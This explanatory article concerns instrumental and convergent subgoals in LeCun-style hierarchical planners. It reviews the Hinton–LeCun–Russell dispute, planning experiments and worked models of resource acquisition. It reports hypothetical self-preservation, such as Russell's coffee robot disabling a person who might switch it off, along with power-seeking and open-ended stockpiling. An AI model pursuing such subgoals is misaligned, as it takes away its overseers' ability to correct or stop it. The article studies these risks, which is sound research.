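# Instrumental subgoals in hierarchical planners with a fixed cost

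## Background: planning against a fixed cost, and the dispute over subgoals

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a planner is a system that chooses its actions by predicting their results. Its *world model* takes a description of the present situation and a sequence of possible actions, and predicts the situation that would follow. A *cost* assigns each predicted future a single number, with lower numbers for results the designers prefer. Before the system acts, a search procedure tries many sequences of actions in the model and keeps the one whose predicted future has the lowest cost.

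The system then usually carries out only the first part of its plan, observes what happened, and plans again from there. This *replanning*, which engineers call model predictive control, limits how much the model's errors can accumulate. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) traces the use of predictive models in control to the 1950s.

Suppose a cart must bring a parcel to a door 30 metres away, and a plan's cost is the distance in metres between the parcel and the door when the plan ends. The battery holds enough charge for 20 metres. Driving straight to the door leaves the cart 10 metres short, so that plan costs 10. Driving first to a charger 5 metres away and then to the door costs 0, so the planner picks that plan. The cost has no term for chargers, so the plan includes a stop at one only because the stop lowers the cost.

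A detour to a charger is harmless, but a far more capable planner with a harder task might find that the plan with the lowest predicted cost also involves collecting money or computing power, or making sure that nobody interrupts it. The designers can add terms to the cost that penalize such plans. AI researchers disagree about whether designers can also do this for plans they never thought of.

### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

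The most developed proposal for building general intelligence out of planning comes from a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He proposed a way to combine several ideas and did not claim to have originated any of them. Meta AI's summary for general readers, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists six modules in the proposed system.

The *perception* module estimates the present state of the world from sensor signals, keeping the small part that matters for the task. The *world model* fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions. It works on a *latent state*, an internal summary of the situation that leaves out some detail, so it does not predict every pixel. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares such summaries to the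 ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring where each molecule is. A *short-term memory* stores past and predicted states with their costs.

The *cost* module computes the number that the system works to keep low, which LeCun calls energy and likens to discomfort. This number is a *top-level cost*, meaning a single score that rates predicted futures and governs the whole system. It is the sum of two parts.

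Designers write the first part, the *intrinsic cost*, by hand. For a robot, it might rise when outside forces overload the body, the battery runs low, or the robot uses a dangerous tool, and fall when the robot stands up or people nearby show joy. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may change this part afterwards, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

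The second part, the *trainable critic*, learns to forecast the output of the first, the hand-written part that defines what counts as bad. Running the world model takes a lot of computation, so a plan can look only so far ahead, and the critic estimates the discomfort beyond that point. To train, it retrieves an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost that the system recorded some time later, and adjusts itself until its forecast is close to that cost.

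The *actor* proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, the cost module scores it, and the actor revises the proposal. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means that the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change the cost. The actor can then use this information to adjust its proposal to lower the cost. Where this doesn't help, as with choices between a few distinct options, it can use older search methods. It then sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors.

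LeCun calls this deliberate process Mode-2. His actor also has a reactive Mode-1, in which a trained policy maps the present state straight to an action without running the world model or evaluating the cost. The policy can learn by copying the results of earlier planning. Arguments about what a planner will choose therefore apply directly only to Mode-2, though a Mode-1 policy trained this way will reproduce whatever was in the plans it copied.

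The *configurator* prepares all the other modules for the task at hand and sets subgoals for the system. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to break a complex task into pieces. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms that never change, but the configurator can raise or lower their weights, so the cost is not entirely fixed. LeCun warns that elaborate reweighting may make the basic drives hard to control, including the terms that serve as safety guardrails.

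No robot could plan a meal as one long sequence of finger movements, so LeCun stacks several levels of prediction. The result is a *hierarchical planner*, whose higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. In Meta AI's example of a cook making crêpes, a higher level predicts that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and fry the batter, while a lower level predicts the path of the hands from one millisecond to the next. When the higher level has found its best plan, the states it predicts along the way, such as a bowl of properly mixed ingredients, become targets for the level below. These targets are called *subgoals*. A hierarchical planner produces them as part of its normal operation, so we can expect them without assuming that the planner is ambitious.

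LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) divides the cost more simply. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which his slides define as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", are added to it. More generally, a *guardrail term* is any term in the cost, or any constraint on the plan, that designers add to rule out harmful plans. LeCun applies his guardrails to every state along the predicted path, so that a plan cannot pass through a disastrous state to reach a good outcome, and he repeats them at every level of the hierarchy. He concludes that such guardrails can make a system "safe by construction". This is a strong claim, since the guardrails score predictions, and the same slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

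LeCun now pursues the programme outside Meta. Observer reported in June 2026 that he had left the company in late 2025 and become executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris startup with Alex LeBrun as chief executive. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced in March that the company had raised $1.03 billion to build systems that plan and are "controllable and safe". Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. AMI Labs is considering uses in industrial control, robotics and health care. A news article on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board quotes LeCun as saying that the company's approach will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models, and that prototypes with "some level of common sense" already exist. He has also warned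 against expecting quick results, so the dispute over what these planners will do still mostly concerns a design.

### Instrumental and convergent subgoals

The cart's stop at the charger is an *instrumental subgoal* because the system pursues it only to lower the top-level cost. If someone moved the door to within 20 metres, the plan would no longer include the stop.

LeCun's robot, by contrast, might have a low battery written into its intrinsic cost, giving it a built-in drive to head for a charger even with no task to perform. An onlooker at the charger could not distinguish it from a machine pursuing an instrumental subgoal, but the difference matters for safety. Designers can prevent a built-in drive by leaving it out of the cost, but this does not work for an instrumental subgoal, because they never put it there.

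Some instrumental subgoals help with almost any task. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced goal-seeking systems of nearly any design would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. These included protecting themselves, protecting their goals from change, improving themselves and acquiring resources. He argued, for example, that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off.

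Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He expected many intelligent agents to pursue such values, and his list of them resembles Omohundro's. In planning terms, a *convergent subgoal* is an instrumental subgoal that is useful under a wide range of top-level costs. Candidates include having resources and not being switched off.

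Bostrom's definition concerns whether something, such as holding more resources, would help lower the cost for many different costs, while Omohundro's concerns what a system will tend to do. The two nearly agree for a planner that has a good world model and plans far ahead, because its search will find whatever helps. They may differ greatly for a planner that looks ten seconds ahead, since more money would help it but no plan it can consider would get it any.

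One can also accept both definitions and still think LeCun's planners will be safe. Bostrom wrote of a wide range of goals, but not all, and a goal that includes good guardrails might fall outside that range. Omohundro's drives appear unless something counteracts them, and LeCun proposes to counteract them.

### The dispute

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that any AI system that is smart enough will soon form two subgoals, to survive and to gain more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He was talking about agents of any kind, not planners in particular, and in Rogelberg's account he did not work out the forecast for any specific design. He proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would care for people as a mother cares for a baby. He argued that trying to keep a smarter machine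 subservient would not work.

LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In LeCun's proposal, the architecture allows a system to act only towards the objectives people give it, within guardrails. He named subservience to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with many low-level rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

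Hinton and LeCun agree less than it seems. Hinton had just argued that subservience would fail, yet LeCun listed it among his guardrails. LeCun's reply, as The Decoder relays it, also didn't address the forecast about two subgoals. It bears on the forecast only indirectly. If the guardrails assign a high enough cost to every harmful way of staying on or gaining control, the planner will never select such a plan.

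LeCun put the point more strongly in a reply to Bengio, which a personal blog quotes in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). He wrote that, by construction, the system "must" fulfil its goal and "must" abide by its guardrails. This is right in the sense that a planner that works as intended minimises only the cost it has. But Hinton's subgoals could come from a planner that minimises its cost perfectly well, if the guardrail terms fail to describe some harmful way of doing so. The two sides disagree mainly about this possibility.

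*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a 2019 Facebook exchange that followed a *Scientific American* article in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the danger does not depend on such a drive. In a toy model where a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, and a person might switch it off, the best plan includes disabling that person if the robot has the means. Zador answered that outside the toy model such a plan would invite retaliation and would hardly ever be the best one. Bengio thought the main question was whether people can fix misaligned objectives. He suggested that perhaps a 99.9% chance of that satisfied LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

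LeCun made four claims in the exchange that bear on the subgoals of a planner:

- The drive ends with the task. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason for staying on disappears, and its owner can turn it off.
- Safeguard terms suffice. Simple terms in the objective avoid the behaviour that worries Russell, and leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes.
- People can add new terms. When a machine behaves badly in a way nobody foresaw, its handlers can correct the objective, much as legislators pass laws, and more easily, since they can modify the machine directly.
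- Subgoals are weak drives. Instrumental subgoals move behaviour much less than hardwired objectives do, which LeCun supported by pointing to orangutans, non-social animals that show no urge to dominate.

He also proposed defences outside the planner, among them a second machine whose only job would be to neutralise the first.

The third claim predates the 2022 paper and is hard to reconcile with it. In 2019 LeCun counted on people being able to change the objective quickly, but three years later he wanted the intrinsic cost closed to outside modification. He has not changed his view of the larger risk. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he again rejected scenarios in which AI threatens human existence at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, partly on the grounds that large language models are too limited to pose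 such a threat. That reason does not apply to his own planners, which he told the audience in June might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", as Observer quotes him.

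## How one cost becomes a chain of subgoals

LeCun usually explains hierarchical planning with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, as in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024). At the highest level, he minimises his distance to Paris, measured on a very abstract description of where he is. The best plan at that level is to go to the airport and catch a plane. Being at the airport becomes the target for the level below, which minimises his distance to the airport. The best plan at this lower level is to go down to the street and hail a taxi. To reach the street he has to get to the elevator, which requires standing up and opening the office door. The chain ends in millisecond-by-millisecond commands to his muscles.

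He couldn't plan the whole trip in muscle commands. The computation would be enormous, and from his office he doesn't know how long he will wait for a taxi or what the traffic will be like. A rough plan lets him set off, and he fills in the rest by replanning as he goes. In his Harvard slides, LeCun draws the same trip and marks several open questions of this kind, such as whether to leave from JFK or Newark.

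For the dispute over subgoals, it matters who chose each target. In LeCun's design a person chooses only the first:

| Target | Level that aims for it | Who or what chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Being in Paris | Top level | A person specified it |
| Being at the airport | Next level down | Search at the level above found it |
| Being in the street, with a taxi | Lower | Search at the level above found it |
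| Being at the elevator | Lower still | Search at the level above found it |
| Being out of the chair | Lowest level, which outputs muscle commands | Search at the level above found it |

Every target after Paris is an instrumental subgoal. If the office were in Lyon, the search would probably come up with a railway station instead of an airport.

That is how the design should work. In the interview, LeCun did the decomposing himself, and he said that nobody yet knew how to train a system to learn the levels of representation that the design requires. He also doubted that people find such plans by search. He said that most people learn their high-level plans from others, and that someone who had never heard of airplanes probably couldn't work out how to get from New York to Paris. A machine has the same limit, because search can only find means that its world model can predict. If the model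 contains no airplanes, the planner will not make getting to an airport a subgoal of that trip.

### The planning equations

Small planners of this kind now exist. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper from October with LeCun among its authors, built planners with up to four levels and wrote down exactly what each level minimises. (JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture, is LeCun's name for world models that predict latent states instead of pixels.)

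A person gives the planner a picture of the goal, for example a maze with the robot standing in the far corner. At each level, a network called an encoder turns this picture, and a picture of the present, into latent states, which are lists of a few hundred numbers. The top level then looks for the macro-actions that solve

$$a^{(L),*}_{0:H_L-1}=\arg\min_{a^{(L)}_{0:H_L-1}}\left\lVert \hat z^{(L)}_{H_L}-g^{(L)}\right\rVert_2^2 .$$

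Here $L$ is the number of levels, and a superscript $(L)$ marks anything that belongs to the top level. The sequence $a_{0:H_L-1}$ consists of $H_L$ macro-actions, numbered from 0. The world model predicts the latent state $\hat z_{H_L}$ after the last macro-action (the hat marks a prediction), and $g$ is the latent state of the goal picture. The double bars stand for the squared distance between these two states, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. "Arg min" gives the sequence that makes this distance smallest, and the star marks that sequence.

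The top-level cost depends only on the last predicted state. The model also predicts a state after each earlier macro-action, and these intermediate states become the subgoals. The top level doesn't score them, so any intermediate state is acceptable if it leads to a low-cost final state. LeCun's full design differs because its guardrails would score every state along the path.

Each lower level $\ell$ then tries to match what the level above it predicted:

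$$a^{(\ell),*}_{0:H_\ell-1}=\arg\min_{a^{(\ell)}_{0:H_\ell-1}}\left[\left\lVert \tilde z^{(\ell+1)}_{K}-\hat z^{(\ell+1),*}_{K}\right\rVert_2^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left\lVert \tilde z^{(\ell+1)}_{i}-\hat z^{(\ell+1),*}_{i}\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The lower level's plan has $H_\ell$ steps. The $i$-th subgoal, $\hat z^{(\ell+1),*}_i$, is the $i$-th state on the best plan of the level above. The lower level's own prediction for the same moment is $\tilde z^{(\ell+1)}_i$, which an encoder has converted into the latent space of the level above because a distance between the two only makes sense there. There are $K$ subgoals to match, and $\beta \ge 0$ sets how much the earlier ones count relative to the last.

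When the planner replans as it goes, $K$ is 1, so the sum has only one term and the lower level minimises $\lVert \tilde z^{(\ell+1)}_1-\hat z^{(\ell+1),*}_1\rVert_2^2$, the squared distance to the first subgoal. The bottom level solves the same problem with motor commands instead of macro-actions.

Zhang and colleagues ran a three-level planner in a simulated maze. Each prediction step covers 5 simulator ticks at level 1, 10 at level 2 and 20 at level 3. At the start of an episode, level 3 sets up 400 candidate plans of five macro-actions each, so it looks 100 ticks ahead. It improves the candidates by gradient descent for up to 90 rounds, keeps the best one, and passes down the state it predicts 20 ticks from now as a subgoal. Level 2 finds a two-step route to that state and passes down the halfway point. Level 1 finds joint torques that should bring the robot there, and the robot executes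 them for 10 ticks. The planner then receives a new image and starts again from scratch.

LeCun argued in 2019 that instrumental subgoals are weak drives compared with hardwired objectives. In the lower-level equation, however, the subgoal is the entire cost, so nothing at that level competes with it while it lasts. That level also has no information about what the subgoal is for.

He also said that the drive ends with the task, and the equations support this claim better. The planner discards each subgoal after 10 ticks and searches again. But the new search will return much the same subgoal for as long as it still lowers the top-level cost, so the planner can pursue one subgoal for a whole episode.

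### An arm that must first move away from its goal

The most direct evidence that search finds these intermediate states comes from a real robot. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, a two-level planner that a team including LeCun built at Meta and released in April. Its lower level is V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier Meta world model for robot arms. Its higher level learned from segments of up to four seconds from about 130 hours of robot recordings without task labels. Both levels work in the same latent space, and each minimises a distance as in the equations above, except that HWM sums absolute differences instead of squared ones.

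The search method also differs. HWM samples 3,000 high-level plans, keeps the 22 with the lowest cost, samples new plans near those, and repeats this for 15 rounds.

The team gave a Franka robot arm a single picture of the finished scene and the arm's final pose. The arm then had to pick up a cup and put it in the right place. They tried ten layouts five times each. HWM succeeded in 35 of the 50 trials (70%), while a *flat planner*, which has only one level, failed all 50 using the same low-level world model. With a box instead of a cup, HWM succeeded in 60% of trials and the flat planner in 0%. On tasks that involved opening or closing a drawer, HWM succeeded in 25 of 35 trials and the flat planner in 10.

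A simplified case explains the zeros. Suppose the gripper and cup are on a line, with the gripper at 0 and the cup 20 cm to the left, and the goal picture shows both 30 cm to the right. The cost is the gripper's distance from its position in the picture plus the cup's, so it starts at 30 + 50 = 80. Moving the gripper left to fetch the cup first raises the cost to 50 + 50 = 100, while moving it right to its goal position without the cup lowers the cost to 0 + 50 = 50.

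A search that looks only a few movements ahead, or that improves its plan by small changes, will get stuck at a cost of 50, because going back for the cup would raise the cost again. Newark airport presents the same difficulty. It lies west of LeCun's office, so if distance to Paris were measured in kilometres, the taxi ride to the airport would increase it.

A higher level avoids the trap because it can plan the whole task with only two macro-actions. The first ends with the gripper closed on the cup, and the second ends with the gripper and cup at the target. The top level scores only the final state, so the plan's predicted cost is 0 even though the cost rises to 100 along the way. The lower level receives the intermediate state, with the gripper on the cup, as a subgoal, and each centimetre the gripper moves left brings it closer to that subgoal. The drawer results fit this account, since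 the flat planner succeeded only on the two drawer tasks where a straight push or pull was enough.

Another possible explanation was that the world model could not predict what happens when a gripper closes on a cup. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* tests this with handmade subgoals. For each layout, the team prepared a picture of the arm grasping the object. The planner had to reach that picture first and then the final one.

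| Planner | Source of the subgoal | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0% | 0% |
| Flat | A person's picture | 80% | 80% |
| HWM | Its own search | 70% | 60% |
| HWM | A person's picture | 80% | 80% |

The same flat planner that had never succeeded reached 80% when a person supplied the intermediate step. So the world model was good enough, and the flat planner lacked the subgoal. HWM's search supplied one, which gave most of the improvement that the human pictures had given. HWM's cost had no term for grasping, and HWM pursued the grasp only because it led to a lower predicted cost.

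In 21 of the 27 layouts, including the drawers, HWM got the same result in all five trials, so the repeats add little information and the numbers are a little less precise than they look. The cup result is more safely read as about seven layouts out of ten against none, which is still a large difference.

This experiment may tell us little about dangerous subgoals. Grasping the cup was unspecified, but any engineer would have listed it as a step, and the model was trained on recordings of robots handling objects. The experiment shows that search fills in missing means, but not that it finds means that would surprise the designers, which are what worry people like Russell.

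The designers influenced which subgoals turned up without listing any. In HWM a macro-action is a short list of numbers, and the team varied how many. With too few numbers, the high-level planner failed to produce valid plans. With four or more it usually produced valid ones, but as the lists grew longer it increasingly chose subgoals that the lower level could not reach because getting to them required a detour. Four numbers worked best for the Franka. A shorter macro-action therefore pushes the search towards subgoals that the lower level can reach directly. The team tuned this setting for success, and it is unclear whether anyone could tune it for safety, since a subgoal can be easy to reach and still be harmful.

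HWM also helped in simulation, and more so on longer tasks. In Push-T, a benchmark in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, the flat planner's success rate fell from 84% to 17% as the distance between start and goal grew from 25 to 75 time steps, while HWM's fell from 89% to 61%. Model size does not explain the gain, because a larger flat model with slightly more parameters than HWM reached only 15% on the longest version.

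### More levels, and where they stop helping

HWM's two levels share one latent space, whereas each level of H-JEPA has its own. On some tasks, H-JEPA's higher levels leave out fast-changing detail such as the position of a robot's legs.

The largest gain came on Visual AntMaze, the maze task in the example above, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a given spot. A flat planner succeeded 18% of the time, a two-level planner 39%, a three-level planner 73% and a four-level planner 63%. These are averages over three training runs on the same 50 tasks.

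Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the higher levels help only by giving a better measure of progress, one that takes account of the maze's walls. They kept the flat search and changed only the latent space in which it measured distance to the goal. With the three-level model, success reached 22% at best, against 73% for the same model's full hierarchy. A better measure of progress helps somewhat, but most of the improvement needed the chain of subgoals as well.

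They also measured the two kinds of cost along an expert's routes in four simulated tasks. The distance to the next subgoal fell almost steadily, but the distance to the final goal often stalled or rose, as in the cup problem, even though the expert was on the way to success.

Push-T is the exception. At every computing budget the team tried, two levels did at least as well as one, but three did badly. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is the training data. Models with more levels need longer clips, and Push-T episodes are short, so in each pass the three-level model saw only 58% as many training examples as the flat model, and the four-level model only 14%. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added a high-level planner to an already trained world model, tested it on Push-T and a cube-moving task, and likewise concluded that hierarchy does not automatically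 improve performance.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the search itself. In *WARP-JEPA*, they used trained H-JEPA models to compare the original gradient search with a faster network that proposes plans, trained partly to imitate demonstrated behaviour. On Push-T, the gradient search found plans with a much lower predicted cost (16.9 against 73.7) but succeeded slightly less often (in 42% of episodes against 48%). They suggest that an intensive search can find plans that score well only because the world model is wrong about them. They add that a bad subgoal at a high level can misdirect every level below.

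A planner chooses subgoals that its model predicts will lower the cost, and those predictions can be wrong. Some of the subgoals that nobody specified will be useful means to the goal, and others will be mistakes. A designer who tries to anticipate these subgoals by asking what would actually lower the cost will miss the mistaken ones.

### Subgoals learned from demonstrations

A hierarchical planner can predict its subgoals instead of searching for them. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the high-level search with a network that predicts, from the current state, where a successful demonstrator would be 25 time steps later. The planner uses this prediction as the subgoal, and only the lower level searches for actions to reach it. The planner needs no picture of the goal, because the goal is implicit in the demonstrations.

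On Push-T, the better of two versions of this method succeeded in 92% of episodes that began 75 steps from the goal, compared with 4% for a flat planner. From random starting positions, the rates were 82% and 0%. With only 200 selected demonstrations instead of 8,318, the planner still succeeded 76% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with HWM's 61%, because the two groups chose their starting points and goals differently. Some failures came from bad subgoals, including predicted scenes with no disc.

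Whether a planner searches for its subgoals or learns them makes a large difference to which unwanted subgoals it might produce. HWM reaches for the cup because its search found that doing so leads to a lower cost. FF-JEPA's upper level has no cost to lower when it runs. It proposes a state because demonstrators passed through similar states for their own purposes. Such a planner is unlikely to propose a harmful means that nobody demonstrated, except by error. It would, however, copy a harmful means that people did demonstrate, and a guardrail term in the cost could not prevent this at the upper level, because that level does no search.

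LeCun's remark that people mostly learn their high-level plans suggests that a capable system might learn familiar plans from demonstrations and use search for anything new. The arguments about instrumental subgoals would then apply fully only to the part that searches. But a planner that only copies demonstrations is limited. Masip and colleagues trained theirs on successful runs of a single task, and it cannot take on a different goal. LeCun wants planners that can handle situations they have never encountered, which requires search.

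### What the costs and the tasks left out

None of these planners had a guardrail term in its cost. Both levels of HWM and the lower level of FF-JEPA minimise only a distance between latent states. H-JEPA does the same on most tasks, but on Push-T and the cube task it adds a small second term that keeps the lowest level's actions close to the macro-action chosen by the level above. Li and colleagues independently write out H-JEPA's cost with the same two terms. These experiments therefore test how LeCun's planners generate subgoals, but not his guardrails.

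The closest thing to a restriction is a limit on macro-actions. HWM and H-JEPA both keep a record of about 4,000 macro-actions from training. During the search, they hold each number in a macro-action within the range that covers the middle 96% of that record, to keep the search where the world model is accurate. This also makes it hard for a planner to choose a macro-action very unlike its training data, which may rule out some strange subgoals. But the limit applies to each number separately, so unusual combinations remain possible. It also doesn't restrict the order of familiar macro-actions, so it would allow a harmful plan made entirely of ordinary movements.

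These planners had little opportunity to do anything worrying, because their tasks were to move a cup, push a block or walk through a maze. There was no money or computing power to acquire, and no plan could have gained more time, because each simulated episode had a fixed number of steps. The planners also planned only a short way ahead. HWM's plans on the Franka were two macro-actions long, and its higher level had learned from stretches of at most four seconds. Somebody in the laboratory could presumably have switched the arm off, but the model would have learned little about that from short recordings of robots handling objects.

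The only other agent in H-JEPA's simulated tasks was a dot that wandered through four rooms while the planner steered a second dot to its goal. The wandering dot moved independently of the planner's dot, could not collide with it and had no effect on the task, so no plan could have lowered the planner's cost by getting the wandering dot out of the way.

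## When gathering resources becomes a subgoal

The experiments don't show what a planner would do in a world with resources to collect, but we can still work out on paper when a plan needs a resource and how much it needs.

Researchers in classical planning have an exact test for need. Classical planning describes a situation as a set of facts, and each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a *landmark* as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Let $I$ be the facts that hold at the start, $G$ the facts that make up the goal, and $\mathrm{Result}(I,P)$ the facts that hold after a sequence of actions $P$. A fact $L$ is a landmark if, for every plan $P=\langle a_1,\dots,a_n\rangle$,

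$$G\subseteq \mathrm{Result}(I,P)\;\Rightarrow\; L\in \mathrm{Result}(I,\langle a_1,\dots,a_i\rangle)\ \text{for some } 0\le i\le n .$$

The cart with 20 metres of charge and a door 30 metres away has such a landmark. If there is only one charger, every plan that delivers the parcel includes a moment when the cart is at that charger.

To test whether a fact is a landmark, a program can delete every action that would make the fact true and check whether the goal is still reachable. Without the drive to the charger, the cart can't reach the door. In general this check is as hard as deciding whether a task has any solution, so practical programs run it on a simplified problem and find only some of the landmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues then passed the landmarks to an ordinary planner as subgoals, a few at a time. This made two versions of a planner called FF consistently faster across eight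 kinds of problem, though the plans were usually slightly longer.

### Landmarks that many goals share

A convergent subgoal has to help with many goals, but a landmark is defined for only one. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) count how many goals share each landmark, which they use to guess an agent's goal from its actions. In their example, a robot hand is about to stack lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. Block D starts on top of another block, and all three words need it on the table at the bottom of the stack, so the hand must pick up D whichever word it is building. Placing E on D is a landmark for RED and BED only.

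Each landmark has a uniqueness value, which is 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that share it. Picking up D scores 0.33, placing E on D scores 0.5, and a landmark found in only one word scores 1. Someone trying to guess the word learns nothing from seeing the hand pick up D. But low scores are useful for predicting behaviour without knowing the goal, because they mark the convergent subgoals.

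Real resources rarely meet this strict definition. A traveller can pay a fare with savings, a loan or a friend's credit card, so none of the three is a landmark. Planning researchers handle this with *disjunctive landmarks*, sets of facts of which at least one must hold. The definition needs a further adjustment for LeCun's planners, because they lower a graded cost and have no goal that is simply reached or missed. We can call a fact a *near-landmark* if it holds on every plan whose predicted cost is within some small margin of the lowest. A convergent subgoal is then a landmark or near-landmark that many top-level costs share.

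Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, finds a similar structure in Aristotle, who held that having an end makes certain conditions necessary. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of advanced AI systems and not expect to eliminate them. This seems too strong when applied to a particular subgoal, since moving the door closer to the cart is enough to remove the need for the charger.

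### How much is worth getting

Whether a plan needs money is a yes-or-no question, but a planner also has to settle on an amount. Let $J(r)$ be the lowest cost the planner can expect when it has $r$ units of a resource, and let $c$ be the cost of getting one more. Getting it pays when

$$J(r)-J(r+1)>c .$$

The price $c$ is in the same units as the top-level cost. It includes delay and risk only to the extent that they raise that cost, plus any penalty from a guardrail term.

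Suppose a traveller has $500 and doesn't yet know the fare. The fare is $400 with probability 0.70, $600 with probability 0.25 and $1,000 with probability 0.05. The top-level cost is 1 if the traveller can't make the trip and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability that the traveller can't pay.

| Money in hand (dollars) | Chance of affording the fare | Expected cost | Saving over the row above |
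|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

If each extra $100 costs 0.02 to raise, the traveller should raise $100 and stop, because the next $400 would cost 0.08 and save only 0.05. If each extra $100 costs 0.01, the next $400 costs 0.04 and is worth raising. Raising more than $1,000 is not worthwhile at any cost above zero.

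The extra $400 helps only if the traveller raises all of it, since a traveller with $700 is no more likely to afford the trip than one with $600. A planner that considers only $100 at a time will therefore stop at $600 even when $1,000 would be better. The flat planner had the same problem with the cup, and a macro-action for "raise $400" would avoid it in the same way. Better planning can thus lead a planner to gather more for the same task.

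Replanning can also reduce the amount of money the traveller raises, because it lets them ask the fare first and raise money afterwards, provided that the chance to raise it doesn't disappear in the meantime. They then need to raise $100 a quarter of the time, $500 one time in twenty, and nothing the rest of the time, which averages only $50.

The demand stops at $1,000 partly because the example has a highest fare. Suppose there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10,000 fare. If collecting money had no cost, the traveller should collect $10,000. At 0.01 per $100, raising the last $9,000 would cost 0.90 to save 0.001, so the traveller should not raise it. A task with a definite end therefore does not by itself limit what a planner will gather. The cost of gathering also matters, and the small planners mostly have no charge for effort. In the original example, a planner with no such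 charge would be indifferent between stopping and carrying on once it had $1,000, and even a tiny charge would be enough to make it stop.

### Costs that never finish

The traveller's task ends on arrival, but LeCun's system acts to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run, which is a task with no endpoint.

Consider a robot whose intrinsic cost rises by 1 for each day it spends with a flat battery. Without spares, this happens on one day in a hundred. Each spare battery halves the risk and adds a one-off cost of 0.1. Over $T$ days with $n$ spares, the expected cost of flat days is

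$$0.01\,T\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n}.$$

Over 100 days, the first four batteries save 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so the robot should get only the first three. Over 10,000 days it should get nine. The number grows slowly because each battery helps half as much as the one before. If the batteries wore out every 100 days, the robot would need about 300 over the longer period, and it might stockpile them if it predicted a shortage.

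With no final day, the savings from any lasting reduction in daily cost eventually exceed any one-off cost. The planner then keeps acquiring resources until another unit would save nothing. Designers can restore a limit by *discounting*, which means multiplying the cost at each later step by another factor of $\gamma$, a number below 1. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a $\gamma$ of 0.99 acts roughly like a horizon of 100 steps, and 0.9999 like 10,000.

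LeCun's 2019 claim that the drive ends with the task therefore holds for the traveller but not for this robot. A short planning horizon may not help much either, because LeCun's critic estimates the discomfort beyond that horizon. If the critic has learned that a full store of batteries usually precedes comfortable days, even a one-minute plan will score better when it ends with more batteries.

The critic could also learn to overvalue resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Although that agent was not a planner, a critic that learned to favour keys would push a planner towards the same behaviour, even when more keys no longer lowered the intrinsic cost.

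### Theorems about most objectives

Several researchers have tried to turn Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments into mathematics. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a world made of separate regions. An agent allocates resources among the regions, and what happens there determines how much it can allocate at the next step.

An agent's best plan can strip a region of resources even when its cost doesn't depend on that region. Suppose the cost depends only on region A, and region B contains 10 units of material that take 2 units to extract. Extraction leaves 8 extra units for A. If A can use them, the best plan strips B, because the agent's cost gives no reason to leave B alone. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that a result built on such specific rules about regions and resources gives only limited support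 to a claim about a wide range of situations.

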